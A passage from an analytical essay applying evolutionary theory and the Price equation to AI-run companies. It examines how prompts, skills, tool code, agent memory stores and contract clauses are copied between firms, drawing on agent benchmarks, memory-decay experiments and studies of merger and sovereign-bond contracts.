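Suppose that each company in a line stocks either heating parts or cooling parts for the year, that 60% of years are cold, and that companies with the wrong stock are never copied. The line does best if 60% of its companies stock heating parts. If the test that guides the search gives its highest score to 80% instead, the formula gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105, so the line grows roughly 10% less in a typical generation. Testing more variants only makes the line reach 80% sooner. Lo and Zhao find that selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such an error in a population, though perhaps slowly. Their result comes from a simplified model without data on companies, but it gives a reason to distinguish selection on real outcomes from selection by a company's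 own tests, since a mistake that scores well on those tests can still hurt the company in the market.

### What skills add to an agent's work

The evolution experiments changed many files at once, but *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skills alone. It gave agents 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and office work, once without skills and once with skills that people had selected for each task, and marked the results automatically. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Skills helped most in the natural sciences, with a gain of 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, with 9.7. Bundles of at most three modules worked better than larger ones.

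These figures probably overstate what a skill adds to an ordinary job, because Li and colleagues rejected benchmark tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists an earlier version of the benchmark with 86 tasks and seven combinations, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

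Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills first and then do the tasks with only those. On all three combinations they tried, the agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. On the same combinations, skills that people had selected raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The run records suggest that the agents did worse with their own skills because they sometimes never opened them, sometimes used up effort on writing them that the task needed, and sometimes wrote skills that were confidently wrong.

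An AI also proposed the edits in DarwinX, and those helped. One of many differences between the two studies is that DarwinX tested each edit and reverted the ones that failed. In its web experiment, it kept 26 edits and reverted 36. If Alder's agents add skills to the company's files and nobody tests them, Birch inherits exact copies of the bad skills as well as the good ones.

Most skills describe the work of a single agent, while a routine in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense involves several members whose actions cue one another. For example, when Alder's customer agent promises a replacement, the stock agent has to reserve the part. Swarm Skills, a specification published in May 2026, extends Anthropic's skill format to such teamwork. A package describes the roles, the workflow and the limits on execution. Without human approval, an accompanying algorithm turns successful runs into new packages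 and revises old ones based on how effective, recent and often used they are. The supporting evidence is a compatibility analysis and one case study on the designers' own software. Swarm Skills shows that people can write coordination down and pass it on as a file, but no one has yet measured how much a team gains from receiving such a file.

### The objection that an instruction is not a routine

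Nelson and Winter's routines are patterns of behaviour, so a file is not itself a routine. The best-known form of this objection comes from the organization researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland. In 2003 they distinguished people's general idea of a routine from its performance by particular people on a particular day. Performances vary, and the variations can change the general idea. They treat written rules and software separately, as artifacts, which may influence a routine without determining it.

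Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, illustrate the point with a failed software implementation. They call "designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action" folly. They see routines as generative systems that produce recognizable, repeated patterns of action, so designing an artifact is a poor way to design a routine. Their criticism applies to company templates, as when Birch's owner copies Alder's prompt, an artifact, and hopes to get Alder's way of treating customers.

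The objection has less force when the same model performs the routine in both companies. Human staff bring their own habits to a rule, and a second branch has different staff, whereas Alder and Birch can run the same version of a model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how repeatable the behaviour then is. It tested nine models three times with the same short instruction and the same 559 chess puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 11.63% every time. The least consistent model, Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, averaged 31.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Longer jobs vary more, as the swings of up to 6 points on software tasks show, and the companies' customers and histories will differ too. But if the model is the same, a copied text can reproduce much of a pattern of action.

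The objection returns when the model changes. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found an early sign of this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, which studied models that developers have long since replaced. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received double the amount. Everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent did better individually by keeping its resources. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, written as short texts, and modified them to make their own. The experiment ran for ten generations, and all the agents in each run used the same model.

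Under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew on average. Under GPT-4o, average resources fell in all five runs, and under Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperation rose only weakly or collapsed after a promising start. The models may also have differed in how they passed strategies on. In the best Claude run, new agents often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read from survivors, while in the best GPT-4o run they wrote less generous ones. If this pattern is real, the model tends to shift a text in a particular direction each time it rewrites it, which would count as transmission change in the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it separately.

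The inherited text also mattered. Claude's success depended on how the population began. In the three runs that reached cooperation, first-generation agents donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed. The strategies grew more elaborate over the generations. One from the first Claude generation started with a 40% donation and then followed an average of recent donations. One from the tenth started at 62%, weighted the behaviour of three earlier donors separately, and reduced its gifts to anyone who had given less than 24%.

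A variation on the game gives a more direct comparison. Vallinder and Hughes added a short passage to the instructions that let agents give up some of their own resources to take away another agent's. Gemini's agents did this in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65% and Claude's in 0.06%. All three models received the same wording, but their agents had developed different strategies by then.

### Moving a prompt to another model

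Newer studies take a prompt that works well with one model and give it unchanged to another. Lesort and colleagues used programs to search for better prompt wording and chess examples, then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the others. Of 49 transfers, 31 improved the receiving model's score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from the search, up to 7.6 points on average, but its prompt made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a small model that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek achieved.

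*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit when it tested models on judging how one statement relates to another. Prompts tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of others by an average of 1.4%. About 90% of the receiving model's answers stayed the same, so most of its behavior on this task came from the model rather than the prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and in a few cases made them worse.

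Some kinds of text seem to transfer between models better than others. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned the task instructions and the chat layout in a prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, which had to sort a jumbled chat into separate conversations. On Gemma-4-12B, the tuned instructions nearly always still helped, while the tuned layout mostly did worse than the original. This suggests that an explanation of the task transfers more easily than a layout adapted to how one model reads.

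Shortening a prompt can also make it less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough* (2026) cut prompts down to the least text that still worked for one model, then tested the short versions on others. Prompts cut down for two of the models, gemma-2-9b-it and Mistral-Small-24B, worked for every other model, with average scores of 96.7% and 88.8%. Cutting those prompts further made them less portable. Another model may need words that the first doesn't, so an owner who trims Alder's prompt to save money could weaken it in companies that will run on a different model.

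### Prompts and skills against the four tests

If the owner includes Alder's prompts and skills in the package, Birch receives them as exact copies or as links to a fixed version. Changes persist because the next package contains the edited text. The experiments with skills and evolved harnesses found that differences in the text change how well agents work, but no study has yet measured the effect of such differences on companies' profits.

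Prompts and skills therefore pass all four tests as long as the model stays the same. Hodgson and Knudsen worried that copying in business might be too inaccurate for selection to work, but this is mostly not a problem for text used with a fixed model.

After a change of model, the text still replicates exactly but the routine may not, so an observer should measure the copying of words and conduct separately. If all 60 of Birch's instructions match Alder's, the text has an r of 1, even if Birch's new model offers replacements on only half as many of the qualifying orders. Since developers withdraw rented models after a year or two, most lines of companies will meet this problem within a few generations. A prompt that depends on the quirks of one model is a replicator only together with that model, like the matched instructions and model in the swap test. Plainly stated rules have a better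 chance of lasting, but the new owner would have to test even those on the new model.

### Tool code against the four tests

A program doesn't need a model to interpret it. If Alder's refund program rejects any free replacement above 30 dollars, it will reject one at 31 dollars whichever model requests it. But one model might treat the 30-dollar sentence in the prompt as a strict limit and another as a guideline.

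How the agent uses the program still depends on the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. It compared this agent with the simple one from which the search had started, using 200 of the benchmark's tasks.

| Success rate | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 23.0% | 19.0% |
| Evolved agent | 33.0% | 59.5% |

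The evolved code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points and the other model's by 10. With the starting code, their scores differed by only 4 points, which could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently made much better use of the new features, which included a tool that views chosen lines of a file and a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best one. This agent's code also contained its prompts, so the table does not separate the effect of the programs from that of the text. The improvements carried over to other work. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

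Tool code also affects how much skills help. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same without skills in two harnesses, 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With the same skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. A company that inherits Alder's skills but runs them in a different harness may therefore lose part of their benefit, even if it keeps the same model.

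Tool code does less well than prompts on the first test, because Paperclip's packages carry no code except the scripts in the company's skills. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey of self-improving agents describes, rewrites its own tools during a job, and a new company would inherit those changes only if somebody saved them in a file that the package includes.

Code that does reach Birch arrives unchanged, and later edits to it persist, but it is more fragile than prose. A prompt with a spelling mistake usually still works, while a program with one wrong character may not start. Most random changes would break it, as they would Yudkowsky's machines with encrypted instructions. The evolution experiments avoid this because a model writes each change with a purpose and tests discard versions that don't run. Code can also stop working without any edit. If a payment service changes the interface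 that Alder's refund program uses, the program fails at Alder and Birch on the same day.

Tool code is therefore a replicator wherever the new company receives the code itself. It preserves fixed limits and calculations through a change of model more reliably than a prompt can, but it does not preserve the judgment about when to use them. An owner who wants Alder's replacement rule to outlast the current model should put the 30-dollar limit in the refund program, describe in the prompt which customers should get the offer, and retest that description whenever the model changes.

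## Memory stores

After a year of trading, Alder has a large body of text that its owner never wrote. Its agents have recorded who bought which part, who complained and what the agents offered in reply. They have noted lessons, for example that buyers of a certain hinge usually need the left-hand version. They have also logged decisions, with the reasons or results. The stock agent dropped a supplier after three late deliveries, and a higher price for pump seals lost too many sales.

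Some of this text is raw records, such as a full exchange with a customer, and the rest is notes that an agent distilled from such records. How well a memory survives copying depends more on whether it is a raw record or a distilled note than on its subject matter.

An agent reads only a small part of the store at a time. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory, which lasts and develops, from context engineering, the work of deciding what goes into the limited text a model can read at once. Alder's store might hold 10,000 letters, while the customer agent reads five before it answers a new one. A program picks those five, so a company's memory includes both the content and the program that selects from it.

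### The nearest thing to tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a clerk's sense of which complaints will end in a lost customer. Human firms pass it on poorly because newcomers have to work beside the people who have it. Alder rents its model, and the model's weights do not change while it works, so whatever Alder has learned from its own business must be in files, mostly in the memory store.

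If an agent records only the result of a good decision, the reasoning is lost. But raw records can pass on a practice that nobody has stated as a rule. Suppose forty old letters show Alder's agents offering free express delivery to customers whose fridge has failed. A new agent that reads five of them may well do the same.

Agents do learn from examples in this way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4-mini logs of earlier attempts at simulated household tasks, and its success rate rose from 54% without memory to 90%. Three methods that turned the same experience into written lessons reached 58% to 79%.

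### Copied, summarized or left behind

By default, Paperclip leaves the memory behind when it copies a company. Birch's agents start with empty notes and discover the hinge problem through their own customers' returns, and so will the agents of every later company that sells the part. This also weakens selection, because an owner may choose to copy Alder for how well it treats customers and get a company without the notes that made that treatment possible. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels much of the positive selection term.

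Copying the whole memory is technically easy. The memory tools that *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested keep an agent's memory as files that the agent can create, read, update and delete, and anyone can duplicate a file exactly. Birch then has a record, from its first day, of which suppliers deliver late. The copy also includes thousands of letters about fridges and ovens, which Birch's agents must search through to answer questions about lawnmowers.

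The third way is to have an agent read the store and write a summary for Birch. A few pages are quick to read and can leave out customers' names. But the agent has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what Birch's customers will ask. If Alder's notes give the right part for 1,000 appliances and the summary has room for 250, the other 750 are lost to Birch and to every company copied from it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) identifies the common weakness of methods for shrinking a model's memory as discarding material before the question arrives, with no way to get it back.

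### What repeated rewriting does to text

Summarizing a summary resembles the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of this game in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. A model translated a short English text into another language and back, then repeated the process on its own output, 100 times in all. The researchers used 150 passages each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news. A stronger model then split the results into single statements and checked them against the original.

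One news story originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the version produced by 100 translations into Thai and back, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it and caused an explosion. On news stories, one model lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When the chain of translations used four languages and two models, the original supported only about 5% of the statements in the resulting text after ten rounds.

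A company has little reason to translate its notes repeatedly, but plain rewording also lost facts steadily over 100 rounds, even though the instructions asked for the full meaning. Stricter instructions slowed the loss in translation, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. With the temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

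Agents' own notes can fail more suddenly. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent that worked through a set of everyday computer tasks and rewrote all its notes after each one. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their remedy is to store notes as separate numbered items and let ordinary code merge new items into the list, so that no model rewrites the whole list.

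Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether rewriting notes lowers a model's accuracy even when the source material is correct. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then went through the same puzzles, given the correct solutions, and updated its notes after each one. Afterwards it solved only about 54% of them. When it wrote its notes on all 19 in a single pass, it still solved them all, so the drop came from the repeated updating. In a repeat with 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updating.

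They also varied what the model could do to its notes, using the same puzzles in the same order each time.

| What the model may do after each puzzle | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

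Rewriting reduces accuracy, and so does letting old notes influence new ones. Even the best note-writing method did worse than keeping the records. Deleting helped, which suggests that an owner can safely prune a memory if nobody rewords what remains.

Newer models have the problem too. Four of them worked as general coding agents with full control over their own notes for 400 steps.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
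|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without memory. Starting with good notes doesn't prevent decline either. When GPT-5.4 wrote the notes and the much smaller GPT-5-nano continued them, the notes became less useful to all three models that read them. Birch could inherit excellent notes from Alder and spoil them within months by running on a cheaper model.

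### The arithmetic for a line of companies

Colaco and Lahjouji ran a small experiment comparing an archive with summaries. An agent read a long document containing twelve facts and periodically shrank its working memory. In one version, each summary replaced what came before. In the other, the agent kept all the text and searched it to answer questions. It recalled about 95% of the facts with the archive and between 33% and 56% with the summaries, doing worst when it summarized most often.

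The 5% of facts missed with the archive are search failures, which do not accumulate from one company to the next. If Birch receives the whole archive and passes it on, the fifth company in the line still has every fact and finds about 95% of them. Losses from summarizing compound. If each founding keeps 56% of the facts, the best result with summaries, about 5.5% (0.56^5) remain after five copyings. That estimate is probably too low, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and a fact that has survived one summary is more likely to survive the next. But even at an r of 0.9, a summarized memory loses half its contents in about seven copyings, while r stays at 1 for records that nobody edits.

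A new organization that copies Alder's notes exactly on the day it is founded cannot recover what Alder has already rewritten. If Alder's agents condense their notes every week and keep 99% each time, about 59% (0.99^52) of the early notes remain after a year.

### Inheriting what a company learned

Copying a memory store is Lamarckian inheritance, which passes on acquired traits. When Birch copies Alder's store, it starts with what Alder's agents learned while Alder was trading.

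Lo and Zhao compare this kind of inheritance with selection alone. Their model applies to the companies that stock either heating or cooling parts for the year. Suppose cold years used to make up 40% of years and now make up 60%. Most companies belong to lines in which 40% stock heating parts, but a few belong to lines that already have the new best share of 60%.

With selection alone, no line changes its behaviour, so the population can adapt only as the better line outgrows the other. Its advantage in expected logarithmic growth per generation is

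Δ = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

If the better line starts with a small share q₀ of the population, the expected time to adapt grows like ln(1/q₀)/Δ. With Δ = 0.081, every tenfold drop in q₀ adds ln 10/0.081, or about 28 generations. The wait has no upper limit, because q₀ can be arbitrarily small. If no company starts with the right behaviour, the population never acquires it, because the model leaves out mutation.

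Inherited learning lets the other line change as well. Each generation closes a fixed part λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour f and the best behaviour p:

f(next) = f + λ × (p − f)

With λ at 0.1, the share that stocks heating parts rises from 40% to 42%, then 43.8%, and continues towards 60%. This happens even if no company had the right answer at the start, so the expected time has a fixed upper limit however rare the better line is. Lo and Zhao simulated both cases with the better line starting at one company in 10,000. Cutting the lost growth to 1% of its initial level took about 145 generations with selection alone and 22 with inherited learning. The 22 follows almost directly from λ. Lost growth shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the current share and the best one, so the gap has to fall to a tenth of its initial size. It shrinks by 10% each generation, and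 0.9^22 is about 0.1.

The parameter λ combines how much a company learns with how faithfully it passes the learning on, so it matters how a memory is copied. If a year's experience would justify closing a fifth of the gap and Birch receives all of that experience, λ is 0.2 and the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in about 10 generations. If a summary loses half of the effect, λ is 0.1 and this takes about 22 generations. In this example, selection alone would be faster in the long run if λ were below about 0.08, partly because learning makes the lines more alike, which weakens selection.

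These results assume that companies learn in the right direction. Suppose Alder's agents judge their work by the ratings customers give after a chat. Their notes will fill with evidence that generous refunds earn high ratings, and Birch's agents will inherit those notes and add to them, whether or not the refunds are profitable. Lo and Zhao prove that when a line also generates and tests variants of itself, a wrong target makes it settle on the wrong behaviour while its measured performance keeps improving.

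The market corrects small errors of this kind more slowly than large ones. If the misguided line settles on stocking heating parts in 80% of its companies, the line at 60% needs roughly 44 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. If the misguided line settles on 65% instead, the better line's growth advantage falls from about 0.105 to about 0.005, and the same change takes some 850 generations. At one generation a year, even the faster correction would take more than 44 years to finish. The model isn't based on company data, but it shows why the choice of measure matters more when memory is inherited, since errors spread as quickly as lessons do.

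### The design of a memory is tool code

The program that stores, finds and presents memories can be passed on separately from the memories. Birch could receive Alder's program with an empty store, or Alder's records with a different program. The program is tool code, and a search can improve it in the same way as other parts of the harness.

Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, searched for memory programs that help a model answer questions about long past conversations. They started from a program that stored nothing. In each of 20 rounds, an AI agent wrote a new version after reading the earlier versions, their scores and a diagnosis of their mistakes. On one benchmark, the best evolved program answered 87.9% of questions correctly, against 80.9% for a model given the conversations directly. On another, the best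 evolved program reached 77.0%, against 66.0% for the best existing method. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same questions to choose which evolved programs to report.

The evolved programs kept the raw conversations. When Ding and colleagues showed the answering model in one program only the extracted notes, without the raw passages, accuracy fell by 12.2 points on one benchmark and 6.5 on the other. This agrees with the puzzle experiments, even though the search could have produced any design.

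A program's design can also make memories less dependent on one model. Two evolved programs both scored 79.8% on questions about dates with GPT-4.1 mini. With a Qwen model, one fell to 43.8% and the other only to 70.9%. The second program turned phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates before the model answered, which probably explains the difference. Otherwise, "last week" in Birch's copy of Alder's letters could mean a week before Birch existed. An owner who copies a memory should therefore copy the program with it, or check that the new program handles such phrases.

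All of this evidence concerns answering questions about conversations. Ding and colleagues leave open whether the same designs suit agents that must learn to do a job from experience.

### Old lessons in a new market

Birch sells parts for garden machines, so much of what Alder learned may be useless there or even harmful. Experiments support this worry. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' work, the more lessons an agent accumulated from one household task, the more they interfered with a related task that added a cleaning step. In a series of 15 science tasks, an agent that kept one set of notes for all of them ended 203 points behind an agent that wrote fresh notes for each. According to a reviewing model's assessment, the joint notes accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast.

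Raw records are safer in a new market because rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. "Buyers of hinge 204 for this oven need the left-hand version" becomes "customers who order hinges usually need the left-hand version", and Birch's agents then send the wrong hinge for a mower. A copied letter still mentions the oven, so an agent can see that it does not apply to a mower.

Raw records can still be out of date. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory once facts had reversed, while withdrawing contradicted entries kept accuracy up. If Alder's unreliable supplier has since improved, Birch should get the later entry and lose the earlier one, which is possible if every record is dated.

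A swap test before launch can show whether a particular company's records help another. Birch's owner should run garden-machine enquiries with and without Alder's records, and keep the records only if they help.

### When the owner may not copy

Alder's customers gave their addresses and complaints to Alder, and Birch is a separate company. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Contracts can also restrict reuse. A supplier may have shared its price list on condition that Alder keep it confidential, and the agents may have quoted those prices in hundreds of notes.

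This objection applies most strongly to raw records, the form that copies best. Summaries avoid some of the legal trouble but lose the detail. One compromise is to have a program delete names, addresses and confidential prices and leave every other word alone. The deleted material has an r of 0 and the rest an r of 1, and repeating the procedure for the next company loses nothing further. Some risk remains, because an unusual complaint can identify a customer without a name. Lawful copying may therefore pass Alder's knowledge of parts and suppliers to Birch, but not its knowledge of particular people.

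### Whether memory is a replicator

Raw records can be replicators. If the owner copies them, Birch has an exact copy that keeps later additions. Tests show that such records can change how well agents work, but nobody has yet measured the effect on companies' profits. The replicator is the single record, since the store as a whole changes every day.

Notes that agents keep rewriting are poor replicators, even though they are also text files. Their wording passes to Birch intact, but the knowledge in them has usually decayed before they are copied and keeps decaying afterwards. Prompts, by contrast, can stay the same for months because nobody has a reason to reword them every night.

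In practice, most memory does not replicate, because company templates leave it out. An owner who wants Birch to benefit from Alder's experience should copy the permitted records unedited, with their dates. The owner should also put the few most important lessons in the prompt, each with its conditions, but only after testing them in Birch's own trade.

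## Contracts and capital structure

The supplier's promise that makes Alder's 30-dollar rule affordable is in a supply agreement, which Alder's lawyer probably wrote by editing an older one. Lawyers usually draft contracts this way, and researchers have traced how contracts descend from earlier ones across thousands of documents.

### Family trees of merger agreements

Listed American companies must file their merger agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, collected 12,407 agreements filed between 1994 and 2014. A program compared some 77 million pairs by counting the word insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. Agreements that don't derive from a common source share little wording, even when they serve the same purpose. After the program removed the 500 most common words,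 99.76% of pairs were less than 25% alike. A pair above that level is probably a copy and its source, or two close relatives. The method found a clear precedent for most agreements.

Agreements are copied inaccurately, typically sharing about half their text with their precedents. The median drafting job involved about 22,000 insertions and deletions in a document of roughly 27,000 words, although replacing one word counts as two edits. If each copying kept half the text (an r of 0.5), only 0.1% of the original would remain after ten copyings. The family trees are consistent with this, since after ten generations an agreement was hardly closer to its ancestor than to a random agreement. The true r may be even lower, because the method identifies precedents by similarity and would miss one that lawyers had almost completely rewritten.

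Some of this editing suits the new deal, but Anderson and Manns think much of it is cosmetic. When the same company made another acquisition, on average more than 70% of the text stayed the same, which they attribute to pressure from the client. Those deals may also have been more alike. Lawyers seem to choose precedents because they know them, more than because they fit the deal. The buyer's law firm had worked on the precedent in about 59% of the cases where the study records its role, while two thirds of precedents came from a different industry. Hundreds of lawyers spent over 15 years on the American Bar Association's model merger agreement, published in 2011, yet only one agreement in the collection was more than 50% similar to it.

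*Boiling Down Boilerplate in M&A Agreements* (Anderson and Manns, 2019) reports preliminary evidence that standard wording also changes from one agreement to the next within a line of descent, and that it diverges between lines that share an ancestor.

With a printed form, by contrast, people fill in the blanks and leave the rest alone, so its tenth descendant is about as close to the original as its second. Banks trade derivatives under a standard agreement of this type. The fidelity of a contract therefore depends on how people use it, and an AI-run company could choose either practice. Alder's agents could keep one supply agreement and change only names, parts and prices, which would bring r close to 1, or they could write a new agreement each time from whatever older ones they find.

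The evidence on AI drafting so far suggests that lawyers are taking the second course. *M&A Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports the views of Melissa Sawyer of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. She attributes the growing length of merger agreements to lawyers who use software, now with AI, to quickly assemble drafts from several precedents, and she complains of "feature creep" and "recency bias". This is one practitioner's observation without measurements, but it gives a reason to doubt that easier copying will be more faithful.

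### How a clause spreads

Research on government bonds can show whether a clause still has the same effect after lawyers reword it, because it records what the terms provide. Word counts can't show this. Under an older kind of bond, a country in financial trouble could reduce its payments only if every bondholder agreed, so a single holder could block the reduction. A collective action clause lets a large majority, often 75%, bind the rest.

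Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, studied more than 700 bonds issued by about 75 countries between 1990 and 2011. They sorted the bonds by five voting terms and named each combination of terms after an early user. These are the results for bonds under New York law.

| Period | Bonds | Ireland 1967: all must agree to change payments | Mexico 2003: 75% can agree | New combinations |
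|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 35 | 80% | Not yet in use | None |
| 1995–2001 | 137 | 86% | Not yet in use | 4 |
| 2002–11 | 284 | 17% | 55% | 5 |

The old combination kept its share through the Mexican crisis of 1995 and the Asian crisis of 1997–98, although both crises exposed its faults. In those years only small borrowers with lesser-known law firms tried alternatives. After Argentina defaulted in late 2001 and the International Monetary Fund proposed a bankruptcy court for countries, the large borrowers expected a new standard and competed to write it. Mexico's and Brazil's 2003 bonds used the same voting thresholds for changing payment terms as earlier bonds from Kazakhstan and Egypt.

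The delay occurs because few borrowers want to be the first to use a new clause. The first user bears the risk that a court will read it in an unexpected way, while everyone else can wait and copy it if it works.

These data show which terms each bond had, but not which document its lawyers copied. Kazakhstan's 1997 combination matched one that Indonesia had used in 1983, yet Choi and colleagues treat it as an independent innovation because Indonesia had dropped it. The merger trees are better evidence of descent. The bonds show how fast a change can spread without selection among borrowers. No country disappeared because of its old clause. Existing borrowers revised their terms, so the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

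### Why a clause can last without helping anyone

On the optimistic view, a clause survives because it solves a problem. *The Evolution of Contractual Terms in Sovereign Bonds* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) finds some support for this view in 1,385 bonds from 119 issuers between 1960 and 2011. The safest borrowers, such as the United States and Germany, issue bonds that state little beyond interest, maturity and currency. Riskier countries' bonds averaged six to eight clauses before the debt crisis of the 1980s and more than fifteen afterwards. Among eight countries that restructured their debts, the share of bonds that waived the country's immunity from lawsuits rose from 13% to 98%. However, in comparisons of each bond with the same country's previous one, those eight had not changed their terms significantly more than other countries after the crisis. Much of the change was therefore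 market-wide, which one would not expect if each borrower's own record determined its terms.

The pari passu clause is the best-documented case on the other side. The Latin phrase means "on an equal footing", and the clause has been standard in government bonds for over a century. In the older version, a bond ranks equally with the country's other debts. Later versions added words such as "in right of payment", and nobody was sure what difference they made. In 2011 a New York court decided that the wording in Argentina's bonds required the country to pay investors who had refused its debt settlement whenever it paid those who had accepted.

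The ruling let researchers test whether lawyers had chosen the different versions of the clause on purpose. If they had, they should have kept those versions or found new ways to express the difference. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, followed 691 bond offerings by 90 countries from June 2011 to December 2016. Lawyers were slow to revise the clause, and when they did, they went back to a single version. The study concludes that the variation resembled random mutation more than design. Lawyers had repeated the clause until it lost its meaning, and nobody had a reason to check the small changes drafters made along the way.

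*Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) explains that practitioners had thought the clause harmless and not worth deleting, until it helped the holdouts obtain a settlement worth billions. In a sample of current bonds, Scott and colleagues found seventeen kinds of harmful or ambiguous wording, many of them in several contracts, although an older school of thought held that "harmful heuristics, like harmful mutations, will die out". They also interviewed 31 experienced lawyers. Some of the wording looks like a blunder, and some looks like a deliberate attempt to help the borrower. The borrower's lawyers do most of the drafting, while the bankers who nominally represent the buyers mainly want to sell the bonds, and any default is years away.

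Selection cannot remove a bad clause until the clause does damage. Suppose Alder's supply agreement, copied from one in the machine-tool trade, requires complaints about faulty goods by registered letter within ten days. For six years nothing goes wrong. Then Alder's agents report a bad batch of pump seals by email and lose the claim. By then Birch and three other companies have the same clause in their agreements, and it has not made any of those agreements less likely to be copied.

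A contract clause can also spread for reasons unrelated to the client. How many later agreements copy it depends largely on how much work its law firm gets and how recent the deal is. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, the clause's interactor may be the law firm. In that case the clause is a replicator, but the success of the company that signed the contract is a poor predictor of whether the clause will spread.

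Other terms matter, but nobody is rewarded for improving them. *Precedent Terms*, by Buccola and Hoffman, describes provisions that have real economic effects and vary from contract to contract, yet do not affect the price, so negotiators argue from earlier deals instead. However, Coates, a law professor at Harvard, found that deals with top-up options, which let a buyer acquire enough new shares to complete a takeover quickly, closed 18 days (about 30%) sooner and had a 6% better completion rate. These are associations, and buyers may have used the option in deals that were easier anyway, but they suggest that a clause can be worth copying.

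### The wording and the promise

When Birch's owner copies Alder's supply agreement and changes the name at the top, Birch gets the wording but not the supplier's promise to bear certain costs. An obligation holds between particular parties and arises when they agree to it. The supplier agreed with Alder and has made no agreement with Birch.

Alder could try to transfer the obligation itself. The law generally lets a company assign some of its contractual rights unless the contract forbids it, but Alder would no longer hold the rights it assigned, so assignment fails Aunger's duplication test. Alder also usually can't transfer its own duties without the supplier's consent.

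The supplier may offer Birch the same deal. Birch then has an obligation like Alder's. The copied wording helped to produce it, but the supplier also had to agree, and could have refused because Birch is new, orders little or sells lawnmower parts. A swap test would show how much the wording contributes. Birch's owner could offer Alder's agreement to half of its prospective suppliers and a standard form to the rest, then compare the terms they accept.

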